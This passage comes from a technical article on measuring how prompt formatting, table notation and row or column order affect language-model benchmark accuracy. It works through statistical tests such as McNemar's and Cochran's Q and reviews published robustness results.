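| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Every format scores 50%, so the spread is 0. But questions 2 and 3 flip, so the flip rate is 50%. The total variance is 0.25, and 0.125 of it comes from changes within rows, so the brittleness score is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. A tester who reported only the spread would conclude that format made no difference. Complete systems that read uploaded files can also have similar average scores across formats even when many questions flip.

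If the model had answered question 3 correctly only in formats 1 and 2, as it did question 2, those two formats would have scored 75% and the others 25%, a spread of 50 points. The flip rate and brittleness score would have stayed the same, because they measure how often answers change, whether or not the changes favour a particular format. A tester should therefore report them alongside the spread.

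The brittleness score is also a share of the total variance. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in all four formats and each of the other two right in two formats. Only 2% of the questions flip, but accuracy is 99%, so the total variance is 0.0099, and V_prompt is 0.005 of that. The brittleness score is about 0.51, slightly higher than in the small grid where half the questions flipped. Strong models can therefore have high brittleness scores on easy benchmarks even though format rarely changes whether their answers are right.

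The flip rate can rise but not fall as a tester adds formats, so the average flip rate over pairs of formats is a fairer way to compare studies that used different numbers of formats. All these measures use only whether each answer is right or wrong, so they miss cases in which a new format changes one wrong answer to another.

### How much spread chance produces

Suppose format has no effect, and a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. A tester tries each of ten formats on 100 questions. The standard error of each accuracy, meaning its typical distance from 70%, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Some formats will score higher than others by chance, and the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

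For ten independent values from a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 3.078 standard deviations. This constant appears in the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, a table for industrial quality control. The expected spread is therefore:

```
  100 questions: 3.078 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100)  = 0.141, or 14.1 points
1,000 questions: 3.078 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) = 0.045, or  4.5 points
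```

So a test with 100 questions per format could have a spread of 14 points with no format effect at all.

This calculation assumes that the results are independent, as they would be if each format had its own random set of questions. A format test normally uses the same questions in every format, which usually makes the chance spread smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains why by separating two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. If the test happens to contain unusually hard questions, all ten formats score lower and the spread doesn't change, so only prediction noise can make the scores differ between formats that have no real effect.

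Using the same questions for every format reduces the chance spread by an amount that depends on the model. Suppose a model always gets 60 of the 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its expected accuracy is still 70%, but only its answers to the last 20 questions can differ between formats by chance. The prediction variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the expected spread is 3.078 × √(0.05 / 100), or 6.9 points. If the model had a 70% chance on every question, sharing the questions would not help, and the expected spread would again be 14.1 points. If it always repeated its answers, the chance spread would be 0.

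### Repeated runs

The easiest way to estimate how much spread to expect by chance is to run the model ten times in one format and calculate the spread of the scores. If format affects the scores, ten different formats should produce a clearly larger spread.

Repeated runs also reduce the noise. With five runs per question in each format, the prediction variance of the average falls to a fifth, and the expected chance spread in the last example drops from 6.9 to 3.1 points. Wang gives a similar calculation for two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the comparison ignores that both models received the same problems, a difference of 11 points is needed for statistical significance. Accounting for the shared problems lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same method works for comparing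 two formats.

Many testers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero. Repeated runs then agree more often, so most remaining differences between formats are real for those particular questions, but they might not hold for others. If CSV beats JSON by two questions out of 100, another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the result. To make a claim about questions in general, the tester has to account for data noise, the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. The tester can estimate it with the bootstrap, which means drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's results in all formats together, and recalculating the difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies.

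Flips need repeated runs as well, since some questions will flip between two runs in the same format. The four-call design from *JudgeSense* carries over directly. The tester asks every question twice in CSV and twice in JSON, then compares the disagreement between formats with the disagreement within them. If a model gets a question right with probability p in CSV and q in JSON, the expected rates of disagreement are:

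```
between formats:                  p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
within a format (average of two): p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
difference:                       (p − q)²
```

Because the difference is squared, moderate effects look small. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, disagreement rises by only 9 percentage points. A model with very noisy answers can therefore appear insensitive. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of coherence in two ways. Through direct calls, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% on reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 points. Inside an agent harness, software that here sent it the items in batches of fifty, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The drop was only 12.4 points, although the judge was less consistent on both kinds of prompt. The researchers therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself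 less than 90% of the time.

### Paired tests

McNemar's test checks whether one of two formats gets significantly more questions right. It ignores every question that the model got right in both or wrong in both. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies it to different prompts for the same programming problems, with this formula:

```
χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)
```

Here b is the number of questions that the model gets right only in the first format, and c is the number it gets right only in the second. Take 1,000 questions with these results:

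| | JSON right | JSON wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSV right | 620 | 90 |
| CSV wrong | 60 | 230 |

Accuracy is 71% with CSV and 68% with JSON. McNemar's statistic is (90 − 60)² / 150 = 6.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.014. If the formats were equally accurate, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time. A test that treated the CSV and JSON results as answers to different questions would give a p-value of about 0.15 and miss the effect.

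When b and c are small, the formula is only a rough approximation. With b = 6 and c = 1, it gives a p-value of 0.06, while the exact version of the test, which treats the seven questions like coin tosses, gives 0.125. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses the exact version to compare three prompts for classifying documents, because some of its counts were small. Larger test sets also make the measured differences between prompts more precise. In the same paper, the margin of error for these differences was about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents and between 1.2 and 2.4 points with 1,001.

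Cochran's Q extends the test to any number of formats:

```
Q = k(k − 1) × Σ (Cⱼ − N/k)² / Σ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ)
```

Cⱼ is the number of correct answers in format j, Rᵢ is the number of formats in which the model gets question i right, and N is the total number of correct answers. A large Q means that the formats differ by more than chance would explain. In the four-by-four grid, every format has two correct answers, so Q is 0. If question 3 goes the same way as question 2, Q rises to 6. (Real tests need far more than four questions.)

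Both tests measure whether one format is better overall. Comparing format 1 with format 3 in the original grid gives b = 1 and c = 1, so McNemar's statistic is 0 even though half the questions flip. So a non-significant result doesn't show that format has no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether balanced flips are more than noise, the tester has to compare them with repeated runs.

Ten formats make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant by chance if the formats made no difference. It's better to start with Cochran's Q, which compares all ten at once, and then correct the pairwise tests for multiple comparisons. Testing only the best and worst formats has the same problem, because the tester chose them for being far apart. A fairer check is to run both again on new questions.

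### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues applied many small changes to eight benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, all older than the strongest models of December 2026. The changes fell into four groups:

- Word-level changes included typos, missing small words such as "of", split or merged words, and runs of extra spaces.
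- Padding added five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing had GPT-4o reword the question.

The October 2026 version of the paper reports these percentage-point losses on the multiple-choice benchmarks for prompts without solved examples. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

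| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

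Both commercial models had their largest losses in the word-level group. GPT-5 lost the most points to typos. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most to runs of extra spaces, and lost 4.28 points to typos. Typos aren't a change of format in the sense used here, because they alter the words. The random spaces are closer to a format change, but the program could insert up to ten of them after any character, including in the middle of a word.

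Padding is the best test of format in this set because it leaves the question intact. The worst padding lowered average accuracy by 1.87 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.77 for GPT-5, compared with 21.61 for Llama-3.1-8B. Extra spaces raised Claude's accuracy by 1.46 points. The effect of padding differed between benchmarks, however. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5, which reflects the variation among the six benchmarks, runs from 0 to 10.91 points.

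Part of Llama-3.1-8B's drop in accuracy may come from the scoring. The prompt told each model to put its chosen letter inside an answer tag, and the scoring program ignored letters anywhere else. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random letters inside the tag would have scored higher, so many replies probably had no letter there.

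The two benchmarks with free-form answers gave more extreme results. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 53.8% to 49.2%. The padding would not break a correct calculation, so Qwen-32B's drop on GSM8K is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the test.

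Romanou and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust to word-level changes. Of 83,870 questions, the model got 3,413 right only with reasoning and 1,454 right only without it, a highly significant difference on McNemar's test. But reasoning reduced the accuracy the model lost to the word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

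The brittleness scores were about 0.5 for most of the open models and over 0.25 for the commercial ones. These are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because each model answered each version of a question only once. With repeated runs, the variance has three parts:

```
Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt + V_run
```

V_run is the variance between runs on the same prompt. Researchers who run each prompt only once can't separate V_run from V_prompt, so any randomness in the model's answers raises the brittleness score. The score also depends on which changes the researchers chose, which here include typos and personas. It therefore doesn't show that format accounts for half of the variation in a model's results.

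Single runs also make the effect on rankings harder to interpret. One change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks disturbed the rankings most, with average rank correlations between the original and changed prompts of 0.63 and 0.67. Adding spaces around punctuation left the rankings fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of these models had similar scores on the original questions, where Llama-3.3-70B averaged 66.4% and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 64.7%. Chance could swap two such models on a single benchmark, so a change in rank means little unless the gap between their scores changes by more than it would across repeated runs.

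## Tables written in different notations

A notation change is the easiest format change to test, and researchers have compared table notations since 2023. Newer models' scores mostly differ by a point or less between notations on small tables, but several strong 2024 models still had gaps of 8 to 13 points between their best and worst notations on tables of many thousands of tokens.

### What it costs to repeat the labels

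JSON repeats the column labels in every row. Key-value records do the same with less punctuation, as in `name: Ben, department: Legal, salary: 52`. In LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use, the labels appear once, `&` separates the cells, and two backslashes end each row.

These are the lengths of the staff list, counting spaces and line breaks:

| Notation | Characters | Times "salary" appears | Characters per added row |
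| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSV | 61 | 1 | 13 |
| Markdown | 113 | 1 | 21 |
| Key-value records | 122 | 3 | 41 |
| LaTeX | 124 | 1 | 20 |
| JSON | 170 | 3 | 56 |
| HTML | 222 | 1 | 49 |

HTML is the longest here because of its tags, but JSON overtakes it at 11 rows.

If the list had 1,000 rows, the last salary in CSV would be about 13,000 characters from its label, while in JSON only three characters would separate them. But JSON also puts each salary 56 characters after the previous one, compared with 13 in CSV, so a model looking for the highest salary has to compare numbers spread across about four times as much text. JSON should therefore help more with looking up one value than with comparing many. Consistent with this, *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON did better than LaTeX and Markdown on lookups but worse on ordered computations across several rows.

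### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*GPT4Table* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), later published as *Table Meets LLM*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seven tasks that test whether a model can find its way around a table. The tables came from Wikipedia, and each prompt included one solved example. Besides Markdown, JSON and HTML, the study used XML, which encloses values in tags, and plain text with a separator such as a bar between cells. The accompanying table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in percent, with the notation that produced each.

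| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the table's first and last cells | 92.3 (Markdown) to 96.7 (HTML) | 96.8 (separators) to 98.3 (Markdown, HTML) |
| Count the rows and columns | 40.7 (Markdown) to 67.0 (HTML) | 73.1 (separators) to 83.4 (HTML) |
| Find merged cells | 71.3 (separators) to 78.0 (Markdown) | 75.0 (separators) to 82.6 (Markdown) |
| Give the position of a value | 39.7 (separators) to 44.0 (HTML) | 68.3 (JSON) to 73.3 (HTML) |
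| Give the value at a position | 47.3 (HTML) to 55.0 (XML) | 57.3 (Markdown) to 60.3 (XML) |
| Name the column with a given number | 35.3 (Markdown) to 63.3 (HTML) | 60.1 (Markdown) to 69.3 (HTML) |
| List the cells of a numbered row | 29.0 (JSON) to 42.3 (Markdown) | 48.3 (JSON) to 50.3 (XML) |

Averaged over the seven tasks, GPT-3.5 got 62.4% with HTML and between 54.7% and 56.5% with the other notations. More than half of HTML's lead over plain separators came from a single task, counting rows and columns. GPT-4's averages ranged from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gap of 3.4 points between the best and worst notation, compared with 7.7 for GPT-3.5. With only 300 GPT-4 samples per task, five equally good notations could differ by about 6 points on one task by chance, so most of GPT-4's gaps on single tasks could be due to chance.

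HTML's lead also depended on the solved example. Without it, GPT-3.5's average fell to 32.0% with HTML, slightly below JSON (32.8%) and separators (33.2%). Several of the tasks refer to rows and columns by number, so the prompt has to make clear whether numbering starts from 0 or 1 and whether the header counts as a row. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, gave models images of tables and compared prompts that stated these rules with prompts that left them out. Stating them raised GPT-5.2's accuracy at naming the first cell by 83.8 points. Some of the low scores from 2023 may therefore be due to models numbering rows and columns differently from the task.

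Sui and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on more ordinary tasks, using four existing datasets of questions and factual claims about tables. The model scored highest with HTML on all four, 3.3 to 4.9 points above its score with the worst notation. But on three of them, its score with plain separators was within about a point of its score with HTML.

Microsoft's *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*, a summary of this work, reports that "delimiter-separated formats (e.g., CSV, TSV)" scored 6.76 percent lower than HTML on average. That figure is the difference in percentage points between HTML and plain separators on the seven structural tasks. The published results come from GPT-3.5 and don't include separate scores for CSV, so they are a poor reason to avoid CSV with a current model.

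### Newer models on small tables

*LTEM* introduces a notation of the same name, which extends Markdown with marks for merged cells. To test it, the researchers compared six notations on five models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Their synthetic benchmark has 4,356 questions about 1,089 small tables, which average 4 to 16 rows depending on the type of table. They also used 515 larger tables from HiTab, a public collection of statistical and Wikipedia tables with nested headers.

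| Notation | Accuracy, synthetic | Prompt tokens | Accuracy, HiTab | Prompt tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSV | 80.8% | 370 | 26.6% | 770 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 437 | 28.5% | 1,078 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 436 | 28.1% | 1,058 |
| LTEM | 81.3% | 449 | 28.9% | 1,101 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 612 | 29.5% | 1,310 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 447 | 29.2% | 966 |

(MultiMarkdown is an older extension of Markdown. The token counts leave out the instructions that explain LTEM's syntax to the model.)

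On the synthetic tables, five of the six notations scored within half a point of one another. LaTeX scored about 3.5 points lower, nearly all because of one model. Over three runs, Qwen3-235B gave 2,377 answers that were right only with LTEM and 398 that were right only with LaTeX, a net loss of 15 points for LaTeX over 13,068 answers. The other four models each lost between 0.2 and 1.1 points with LaTeX compared with LTEM. An average over models can therefore make a notation look slightly worse for all of them when it is much worse for only one.

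GPT-5's accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between LTEM and LaTeX, but for about 4.6% of questions it was right with only one of the two notations (353 times with LTEM and 246 with LaTeX). Some of these differences may be noise, since the researchers left each model at its default temperature.

Scoring accounts for part of the LaTeX gap too. When the scoring program compared only the numbers in the answers, every notation scored between 93.3% and 94.6%.

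The synthetic questions may also make models look less sensitive to notation than they are. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers kept only those for which two small models gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini. This filter removes many wrong answers, but also questions that are hard for small models, which are probably the ones where notation matters most.

Ahsan and colleagues also found small differences between notations for newer closed models. They gave models 700 questions about tables written in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%. Each model answered only five more questions correctly in its best notation than in its worst. The overall scores are low partly because half the questions were chosen from those that these two models often got wrong in an earlier round. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3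 Flash are the newest closed models in these comparisons, but neither is among the strongest models as of December 2026.

### Merged cells and nested headers

A financial report might put "Revenue" above two columns labelled "Q1" and "Q2". HTML and LaTeX can record that "Revenue" covers both, while Markdown and CSV need a repeated word or an empty cell. If models depend on this information, their advantage with HTML over Markdown and CSV should grow as the headers become more complicated.

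On the synthetic tables in *LTEM*, marking the structure explicitly made hardly any difference to accuracy, even when the tables were complicated. With Markdown, accuracy dropped from 84.5% on tables with a plain header to 73.5% on tables with nested headers. With the LTEM notation, which records the nesting, it dropped from 84.7% to 73.7%. HTML's lead over Markdown was 0.3 points on tables without merged cells and 0.6 points on tables with a moderate share of them.

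The HiTab results give the structural notations slightly more support. HTML came first and CSV last, 2.9 points behind, or about 15 of the 515 questions for each model. LaTeX came second, after coming last on the synthetic tables, but the top three notations were only 0.6 points apart, or about three questions. When the scoring program compared only numbers, CSV was 0.4 points behind HTML and level with Markdown, so the 2.9-point gap may have more to do with how the answers were worded than with finding the right cell.

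In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in telecommunications standards, 28% of which have nested headers. They asked each question 16 times and took the most common answer.

| Model | HTML (1,224 tokens) | JSON (893 tokens) | Markdown (707 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
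| Gemma-27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

HTML was best for five of the seven models, and the other two did marginally better with Markdown. Ezzakri and colleagues attribute HTML's advantage to its explicit markup of the hierarchy. That is plausible, but they don't compare the notations separately on nested and plain tables, so the advantage could come from something else about HTML. The biggest gap in the table is also only 3.4 points, and Markdown needed 42% fewer tokens than HTML.

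### Long tables

The staff list would fit in almost any prompt, but a company's full payroll might take up 100,000 tokens. In *LongTableBench*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested 52 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They wrote the tables for each of 850 questions in seven notations: Markdown, HTML, JSON, LaTeX, SQL, XML and CSV. They used the longest version to set the number of rows, so every notation contained the same rows. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

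| Model | Markdown | HTML | JSON | CSV | Gap over all seven | Gap as share of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.2 | 17.2 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 30.6 | 6.3 | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.9 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 48.7 | 13.3 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.7 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.1 | 60.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 12.1 | 20% |
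| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 8.8 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 64.4 | 58.7 | 66.2 | 8.7 | 14% |

These gaps are much bigger than those on small tables, and JSON was the worst notation for most of the large models. Repeating the labels may do more harm than good once a table is this long. Another possible reason is the layout of the JSON. Li and colleagues produced it with pandas, and if they kept the default column-by-column layout, the low scores don't apply to JSON with one object per row.

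Scores fell as inputs got longer. GPT-4o's average over all seven notations was 78.6 in the shortest group of inputs and 54.9 in the longest. The main results don't break down the gap between notations by length, so they don't show whether notation matters more in longer tables. Comparing them with the studies of small tables doesn't show this either, because the models and questions differ.

*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* makes a more direct comparison by running the same open-weight models on two datasets. On MultiHiertt, whose tables have several levels of headers, Markdown scored between 0.7 points below HTML and 1.2 above it. On FinLongDocQA, which has long financial documents, the range was from 0.5 below to 4.7 above. This fits the idea that notation matters more in long inputs. It also suggests that saving tokens in such inputs can help more than recording the table's structure. But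 the two datasets differ in more than length, so length may not explain the different results.

### Weaker models

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on notation, and compare DeepSeek-V3 (15%) with Phi-4-mini (36%). They measure the gap as a share of the model's average score:

```
range = (highest score − lowest score) / average score
```

The relative gap makes a weak model look sensitive to notation even if its scores barely change. In points, DeepSeek-V3 had the larger gap, 8.8 compared with 6.3. The gap in points is better for estimating how many more questions a model would answer correctly with a better notation, while the relative gap is more useful for judging how much of a model's limited ability depends on the notation.

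One of the published ranges is also wrong. The paper gives Llama-3.1-70B a range of 7.7%, which would make it one of the most stable models. But the model's scores run from 39.7 with JSON to 49.9 with Markdown, a range of about 22%.

The results from Ahsan and colleagues fit the expected pattern better. Scores changed by 0.7 points for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, by 4.6 for Qwen3-30B, and by 5.8 for the very small SmolVLM2. But Qwen3-VL-8B's score changed by only 1.3 points, and in the *TeleTables* results, the weakest model had one of the smallest gaps. The strongest models seem to have become less sensitive to notation on small tables, but a tester can't predict a particular model's sensitivity from its size or average score.

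### Whether any notation is best

HTML does well often enough to be a reasonable default when a table has merged cells and token use isn't a concern, but some models do better with other formats. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with Markdown, Llama-3.3-70B with LaTeX, and Qwen2.5-7B with JSON, which was the worst format for the other three. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML with a form of Markdown in 11 agents that search a large set of documents. Seven did better with HTML, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

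A published ranking of notations is therefore weak evidence about a different model, or even about the same model on different tables. Anyone choosing a notation should test two or three candidates on a few hundred of their own questions. CSV or Markdown is a sensible place to start for plain tables, and HTML is worth including if the headers are nested.

### TOON

Token-Oriented Object Notation, or TOON, is a recent notation that aims to carry the same data as JSON in fewer tokens. For a flat table, it declares the number of rows and the column labels once:

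```
staff[3]{name,department,salary}:
  Ana,Sales,41
  Ben,Legal,52
  Chi,Sales,47
```

This takes 78 characters, compared with 170 for the JSON version. Nested data need more lines, with indentation to mark what belongs to what.

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) measured how well 21 models write TOON, which is a different skill from reading it. Each model produced four kinds of record, ten times each. For a flat list of users, 90.5% of the TOON outputs were correct at the first attempt, against 94.8% for JSON, and TOON used 22% fewer tokens. For invoices, the first-attempt figures were 0% for TOON and 90.0% for JSON. Up to three rounds of corrections raised TOON's figure to 52.4%, but by then it had used about twice as many tokens as JSON.

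Instructions account for much of TOON's extra token use. Models can already write JSON, but the prompt has to explain TOON's rules, and every correction sends those rules again. Qwen3-235B used 4,715 tokens over the four records with TOON and 2,772 with JSON. Even for the list of users, TOON took 840 tokens, while JSON took 556 when software restricted the models to valid JSON. *Notation Matters* (2026), which reviews tests of several token-saving notations before trying them in agents, calls TOON's effect on accuracy "highly model-dependent".

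Matveev cites only the TOON project's own repository for the claim that models read TOON accurately. The results for CSV are more independent evidence, at least for flat tables, because TOON's rows differ from CSV's only in indentation. In the *LTEM* tests on small tables, CSV came within half a point of the best notation and used 62% fewer tokens for the table than HTML. A user with a flat table can get that saving without a new notation, and CSV is slightly shorter than TOON.

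## Tables with rows, columns or layout rearranged

### When order carries no meaning

Each line of the staff list describes one person on its own, so its place in the list carries no information. As long as the labels move with their values, reordering the rows and columns should leave the answer to a question Q unchanged:

```
answer(P_r T P_c, Q) = answer(T, Q)
```

P_r is any reordering of the data rows and P_c any reordering of the columns.

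Reordering a table's rows can change the correct answer to questions about order, such as who comes first in the list, so researchers remove these questions, though in different ways. *FREB-TQA* drops every question containing any of 13 words, such as "first", "next" or "above", which removed about 10% of the questions from WikiTableQuestions, a widely used collection based on Wikipedia tables. Dong and colleagues also searched for such words but had people check the matches, and removed only 3.0%. A word list alone also removes questions like "Who was the first champion?", whose answer depends on the dates in the table and stays the same in any row order.

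Rearranging some tables changes their meaning, even if the question doesn't depend on order. If a "Revenue" heading spans two columns, moving one of them away separates that column from its heading. For this reason, *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* limits its definition of order-independence to tables without merged cells or nested headers.

Transposition swaps rows and columns, so the staff list becomes one line of names, one of departments and one of salaries. The three salaries are side by side, which makes the highest one easy to find. But Ben's name, department and salary are on three separate lines, connected only because each is the second value after its line's label. In a list of 1,000 people, a reader might find that the highest salary is the 618th and then have to count to the 618th department.

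### GPT-3.5 on shuffled and transposed tables

*Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 837 questions about 421 tables from WikiTableQuestions. In one condition, the model read the table and reasoned in words. In the other, it could also run Python code on it in up to five steps.

| Arrangement | Reading directly | Using Python |
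| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Rows shuffled | 52.2% | 47.9% |
| Transposed | 51.1% | 12.4% |
| Shuffled and transposed | 37.5% | 9.0% |

Transposition did far more harm when the model wrote Python, because the software took the first row as the column names. Code that looked up the column "salary" in the transposed staff list would therefore fail. The prompt included the table, so the model could have noticed the problem and turned the table back with one extra command, but it usually wrote code for an ordinary table.

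Three further tests examined whether GPT-3.5 could handle the change of layout itself:

- Asked to transpose a table, it got 53.7% of the original tables right, and 51.1% when turning transposed tables back.
- Asked whether a table needed transposing, it was right for 93.4% of the originals but only 32.5% of the transposed tables.
- Shown the first row and the first column and asked which looked more like headings, it was right for 97.4% of the originals and 94.8% of the transposed tables.

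The last two tests require similar knowledge, yet the results on transposed tables differ by 62 points. In one published example, GPT-3.5 correctly listed the headings of a transposed table but then said they were in its first row. So it recognised the headings by their meaning but got their location wrong. The prompt may have contributed to the error, because it included a statement that headings are best placed in the top row.

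Liu and colleagues left order-dependent questions in the test, so some of the 7.3 points lost to shuffling may come from those questions rather than from a weakness in the model. If 3% of the questions depend on order and the model got 60% of them right before shuffling, they could account for up to 1.8 points. Using the 10% from the word list instead, they could account for up to 6 points, which is most of the loss. Transposition keeps the entries in sequence, so order-dependent questions explain less of the transposition results.

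### Moving the row with the answer

*FREB-TQA* tests whether the answer's position matters by moving only the row that contains it to a random place in the top, middle or bottom third of the table. Each question in this part of the benchmark needs only one cell, so a wrong answer can't come from faulty arithmetic.

These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four datasets. The Llama 2 model had additional training on table questions.

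| Change | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer's row to the top third | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Answer's row to the middle third | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Answer's row to the bottom third | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| All rows shuffled | −1.1 | −2.6 |
| All columns shuffled | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Table transposed | −17.3 | −30.6 |

Llama 2 did worse in all four datasets when the answer was at the bottom of the table than when it was at the top. The paper describes a steady decline down the table for the systems it tested, but for GPT-3.5 it appears in only one dataset. On financial tables, GPT-3.5 did worst with the answer at the top. Three of the datasets have fewer than 210 questions of this kind, so a difference of one or two points there is only a few questions. These models probably have a position bias, but it is small compared with the effect of transposition.

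Average accuracy also hides many flipped answers. On WikiSQL, the largest of the four datasets, shuffling the rows lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 0.3 points but flipped 10.4% of its answers. Shuffling the columns lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and flipped 19.1%. The paper has no repeated runs on the original tables, so some of these flips may be ordinary noise.

Three older systems built for table questions did much worse than GPT-3.5 on transposed tables, losing 55 to 61 points each. Further training on transposed tables reduced the losses to 42 to 47 points. These systems had learned from tables with headings at the top, so part of the problem was unfamiliarity, but most of the loss remained after the extra training.

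### Rows or columns

Liu and colleagues left out column shuffling because earlier work had found that it had little effect. In *FREB-TQA*, shuffling columns hurt both language models' performance more than shuffling rows did. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the order. On financial tables, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.96 to 0.95 with the rows reversed and to 0.78 with the columns reversed. They suggest this is because the tables are written out row by row, so reordering rows leaves the text of each row intact, while reordering columns changes every line.

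Measurements inside the models fit this. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each cell, before and after the table is reordered. On a scale where 1 means the cells kept the same relations to one another, moving every row gave averages of 0.32 to 0.77 for five models, and moving every column gave 0.10 to 0.42.

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, got the opposite result on WikiTableQuestions. Their larger models averaged 36% on the original tables, 35% with columns rearranged and 30% with rows rearranged. On financial tables, where few questions are about order, the two changes hurt performance about equally. Order-dependent questions could account for the extra loss with rows on WikiTableQuestions, since the main text mentions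 no filter for them. On balance, the evidence suggests that rearranging columns does more harm, at least for tables written row by row.

### Searching for the worst order

All these tests use orders chosen at random or by a simple rule. Dong and colleagues instead search for the order that most harms a given model's answer to a given question. Even a small table has too many possible orders to try each one, so they represent the order as numbers they can adjust gradually.

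A permutation matrix records a reordering, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The search replaces it with a doubly stochastic matrix, which may contain fractions as long as every row and column adds up to 1. For the three people in the staff list, it could be:

```
0.8  0.1  0.1
0.1  0.2  0.7
0.1  0.7  0.2
```

The second line fills second place with a blend of 10% of Ana's row, 20% of Ben's and 70% of Chi's. This blended row can't be written as text, but a program can compute it by blending the rows' embeddings. The nearest real reordering keeps Ana first and swaps Ben and Chi.

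The search works like this:

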